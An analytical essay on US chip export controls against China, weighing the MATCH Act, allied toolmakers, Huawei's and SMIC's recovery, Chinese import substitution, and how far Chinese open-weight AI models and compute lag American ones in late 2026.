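In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Washington dropped the ban within months. The MATCH Act relies on a similar claim of authority over foreign companies.

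Allied governments at that time had Soviet forces in the middle of Europe and fairly little trade to lose. Kroeber contrasts Soviet and Chinese trade with the United States, and the contrast is even sharper for ASML, which expects a fifth of its revenue to come from China. Washington may have more leverage over toolmakers today if they can't replace their American components quickly, but using that leverage would give them a good reason to start looking for replacements.

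### The case for joint controls

Supporters of the MATCH Act can accept almost everything critics say about backfilling, because the problem disappears if all suppliers stop selling. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) presents the bill as a way to close the gap between American and allied rules. In the worked example, a joint ban costs the US toolmaker no more than a ban by Washington alone, but only the joint ban keeps the machines out of the Chinese factory. CSIS argues that half measures bring few of the benefits of strict controls but nearly all of the drawbacks, because they still push production abroad and encourage China to find other suppliers.

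The allies also have their own reasons to be careful. Allen cites Chinese state-backed cyberattacks on equipment companies and a Dutch newspaper report that a former ASML employee who stole trade secrets now works for Huawei. A government that wants to keep its leading technology company ahead might restrict some sales without any American pressure. Sefcovic said the EU was ready to deepen its coordination with Washington "on an equal footing", so the dispute is at least partly about who decides on the controls.

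This is a good answer to critics who treat backfilling as a reason to have no controls. It is a less convincing defense of the MATCH Act's deadline. The allies agreed to the 2023 controls after quiet negotiations, and a public threat makes it harder for them to look independent when they agree. Joint controls also don't stop Chinese toolmakers from taking the sale. In 2023, however, Chinese companies supplied only about 10% to 15% of the equipment that chip factories in China bought, so there was still a great deal for allied controls to restrict.

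## Huawei, SMIC and a separate Chinese supply chain

Even if every allied toolmaker joins the American controls, Chinese suppliers can still take the lost business. Wang and Kroeber argue that the controls have helped Chinese suppliers take it and have left China's technology companies stronger. Their main evidence in the Foreign Affairs essay is what happened to a handful of companies under US restrictions.

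### The companies Washington cut off

In 2018 ZTE and the memory chipmaker Fujian Jinhua nearly collapsed after losing access to American technology. The 2019 sanctions hurt Huawei badly, but in 2025 it announced that its 2024 revenue was back at the 2019 level. By then it had spent billions replacing American chips and had become one of China's leading chip developers. SMIC, which makes chips for other companies, has doubled its revenue since Washington sanctioned it in 2020. It also learned to make seven-nanometer chips, which many had thought unlikely. DeepSeek produced a reasoning model that only a few companies, all in Silicon Valley, could match.

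Huawei's recovery is less impressive than it sounds, because the company went five years without net growth. If its revenue had grown by a modest 5% a year, it would have ended about 28% above the 2019 level (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). Wang and Kroeber write that companies like Huawei bounced back with the help of "Washington lawyers and lobbyists". To the extent that Huawei relied on that help, its recovery shows that the controls had loopholes, and it may still have needed American goods.

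SMIC's revenue is weak evidence about advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* described the October 2022 rules as a powerful brake on China's most advanced chipmaking, but found that China was adding a lot of capacity for the older chips used in cars and household electronics. The controls may also have brought SMIC orders, since Chinese customers now have more reason to buy from a domestic supplier.

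The seven-nanometer chip is more embarrassing for Washington because US equipment rules covered chips from roughly the 16-nanometer generation onward. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". But making such a chip is easier than making it cheaply and in quantity. Lind and Mastanduno's study of Cold War controls, *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), notes that equipment shortages have caused severe bottlenecks for Chinese chipmakers and limited their yields, the share of chips that work.

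The essay's "Sputnik moment" refers to 1957, when the first Soviet satellite alarmed Americans into spending heavily on science. Wang and Kroeber think the controls had a similar effect in China. They write that Chinese companies are now "bigger, meaner, and significantly less dependent" on American ones than a decade ago. DeepSeek is an odd example. Kroeber told Dwarkesh Patel that it came from a Hangzhou hedge fund manager, not a state program, and that Beijing was reportedly uneasy about it. Its success suggests the controls didn't stop a talented team, but it doesn't show that the controls inspired the team.

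### Designing out American parts

A CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes two ways for Chinese companies to escape the controls. They can "design out" an American part by replacing it with a comparable one, or "design around" it by changing the technology so they no longer need it. Huawei's AI systems are partly an example of designing around. SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, so Huawei plans to link 8,192 weaker chips into one system. Nvidia links 72 in a rack, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

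Designing out American parts can be self-reinforcing. A buyer that fears being cut off accepts a somewhat worse domestic part, and its order gives the supplier money and experience. The supplier's next version is better, so more buyers can switch. Lifting the controls won't necessarily bring them back, because they have already redesigned their products and know that Washington could change its mind. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, 2025) describes a Chinese chip industry hurrying to replace Western technology even as President Trump seemed ready to loosen the restrictions. Hart (2026) writes in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get them under license.

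The technology stack splits when software developers switch too. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, lets programmers use its chips for AI, and Huawei has built an alternative, CANN. Most developers work in a framework called PyTorch, which passes calculations to CUDA by default. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes an adapter that passes them to Huawei's chips instead. Huawei is also investing in a common file format, ONNX, so that models trained on other companies' chips can run on its own. If the adapter and ONNX work well, many developers will hardly notice which chip they are using, but programmers who have tuned their code by hand for Nvidia's chips will still have to rewrite it.

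Huawei wants other companies to adopt its standards. In a presentation, Huawei (2026) offered open access to UnifiedBus, its protocol for connecting chips. It had already promised to publish much of its AI software by the end of 2025 and planned to earn its money from hardware, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei Unveils Next-Gen Ascend Chips, SuperPoDs, and UnifiedBus Interconnect*. Some of its Chinese competitors follow Nvidia's standards instead. Cambricon, for example, makes AI chips compatible with Nvidia's CUDA software, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025). China could therefore replace many of Nvidia's chips and still depend on its software conventions, or end up with several incompatible systems of its own.

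### Who pays for two supply chains

Chinese taxpayers pay a large share of the cost. Wang and Kroeber put direct state support for the chip industry at more than $100 billion since 2014, and write that some of the projects were outright frauds. Chinese AI companies are also worse off when they have to use weaker chips or spend engineers' time moving software.

The United States is also paying for new chip factories, and an older Gavekal note describes both countries' urgency about making chips at home. Duplication is expensive because most of a chip factory's cost comes before it makes anything. Suppose one $10 billion factory could meet the demand for a chip. If China and the United States each build one and both run half full, the construction cost per chip doubles. Customers may get cheap chips for a while as the factories compete, but the owners or the governments behind them take the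 loss.

American suppliers lose customers in China, and foreign buyers may be wary of Chinese suppliers. Developers elsewhere have to choose one system or maintain their software for both, which is hardest for small companies. Neither the essay nor the interview gives a figure for these costs.

### How much did the controls add?

China's drive for self-reliance predates the controls. A commentary on a Tufts University page argues that blaming the controls for it "gets the chronology backward", since Xi Jinping and other leaders have stated the goal repeatedly since at least 2014. CSIS's account of the ZTE case also describes China seeking self-reliance before the October 2022 rules. Wang and Kroeber's own dates support this, because Beijing announced Made in China 2025, which aimed to reduce dependence on imports, a decade before their essay.

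The ZTE case isn't ideal evidence, however, because it was itself an American cutoff. If China tried harder after April 2018, it did so before the 2022 rules but already under American pressure. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are better evidence. Huawei launched them in 2018, according to Caixin Global, the year before it went on the Entity List. Such chips usually take years to design, so Huawei had probably started before the ZTE cutoff as well.

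The controls didn't start China's drive to replace imported chips, but they could still have sped it up. The Tufts commentary doubts even this, because Chinese chip funding doesn't seem to have risen and Beijing already knew how dependent it was. That argument concerns the government, though, and the controls may have mattered more to companies. A private Chinese company used to have good commercial reasons to buy the best foreign part, whatever Beijing wanted. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) put production by Chinese-owned chip companies at only about 6.6% of China's consumption despite years of state funding, so funding alone evidently hadn't persuaded enough buyers to choose Chinese chips. The threat of a cutoff gave companies their own reason to switch, which is probably the controls' main contribution to import substitution.

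Huawei's chairman said that US sanctions had enabled China's chip supply chain to grow (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). In November its founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked The New York Times to pass on his thanks to Trump (Stan, 2026, *Huawei’s Ren Zhengfei on Trump*). A sanctioned company has an obvious interest in making sanctions look foolish. However, in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference, several people called removal from the Entity List the goodwill gesture they most wanted from Washington. The thanks and the wish for removal may both be sincere, since controls that help Chinese chipmakers can hurt Chinese AI developers.

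Kroeber mentions another cause, telling Patel that China shut itself off for almost three years during the COVID pandemic and "got really obsessed" with self-sufficiency. Those years overlap with the restrictions on Huawei and SMIC and with the October 2022 rules, so the effects are hard to separate. The evidence fits his word "accelerant" better than the idea of a Sputnik moment, which would imply that China had been complacent before the controls.

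### Kroeber's walled garden

Kroeber's remark about China's "walled garden" implies that if the controls isolate China further, they add to the American edge in AI applications. He therefore can't easily count all of that isolation as a cost of US policy.

The two views are compatible if they apply to different parts of the technology stack. American chip companies lose when China buys domestic chips, while American application companies may gain if their Chinese competitors stay in the Chinese market. So far the large Chinese cloud companies have mostly stayed there, earning 90% to 95% of their revenue in China, according to Goldman Sachs figures in The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

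Revenue figures leave out one important export, though. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and foreign companies can build applications on them without paying the developer. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment, partly because the controls limit access to advanced chips. If the models come to run best on Huawei's chips, they could also help sell Chinese hardware abroad.

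### The American lead in late 2026

In August 2025 Wang and Kroeber wrote that Chinese developers were at most six months behind and catching up, but in a Gavekal Technologies note dated November 30, 2026, Kroeber and Khawaja wrote that the gap was growing. The note's abstract describes Chinese developers' ability to keep pace as "getting hemmed in on many fronts". The one possible bright spot is robotics and autonomous driving, where China's manufacturing strength helps.

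The best Chinese open-weight model is nevertheless quite close to the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 at its release. By December 3 Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

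Other measures give larger gaps:

| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Raschka's index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI's general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Public tests in *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Cybersecurity, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | 6–7 months |
| Private tests in *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

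Developers can prepare for public tests, so private tests may be a better guide to what the models can do. *How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. If so, the gap had already passed its low point when Wang and Kroeber wrote that it was shrinking. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the real American lead longer.

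Parekh argues that Chinese developers kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies acted against all three. Kimi's short lag may therefore grow, and Kroeber and Khawaja may be right about where Chinese AI is heading even if the latest scores still look good.

The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, examines one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye estimated its power from satellite images of its cooling equipment and used sales data to work out which chips it held. The chips in operation equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the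 world's largest AI data center. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each about a seventh as powerful, so Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

DeepSeek shows how far Chinese companies can get with Huawei's chips. It said in December 2026 that they already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode (December 2026), in "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips". Answering users' questions is generally easier to move to new chips than training a leading model. Hart reports that DeepSeek also plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Somala and Bye rate the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so the new site would have the power of

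160,000 × 0.5 = 80,000 H100s,

or about as much as the data center Cottier and Bye studied. The separate supply chain is real, but still small by American standards.

Chinese companies also still rent a lot of foreign computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put it at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out in October, before Washington restricted remote access.

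### If the controls are working

This weakens Kroeber's argument that the controls are ineffective. In 2025 he and Wang cited how close Chinese models were to American ones as evidence that the controls had failed. But if those models depended on smuggled or rented American chips, their success mainly showed that Chinese firms could get around the controls. A supporter of the controls could use the same facts to argue for stricter enforcement.

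Kroeber could still argue that the controls will fail in the long run. ICLE describes other skeptics who hold this position. They argue that if major advances in AI take ten years or more, China will probably have learned to make its own advanced chips by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom ICLE quotes, thinks China will win in the long term because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term". Kroeber doesn't make the argument in this form in the essay or the interview, but it fits his belief that China will eventually have the whole range of technologies.

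But even on this version, the controls can work for several years, and the essay's evidence about companies can't show how many. Somala and Bye blame much of Huawei's lag on restrictions on lithography machines, and don't expect China to produce its own advanced ones until after 2030. Epoch AI concludes in its fuller report that Huawei's chips will still be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030, even if Huawei keeps to its plans and China's memory makers meet their targets.
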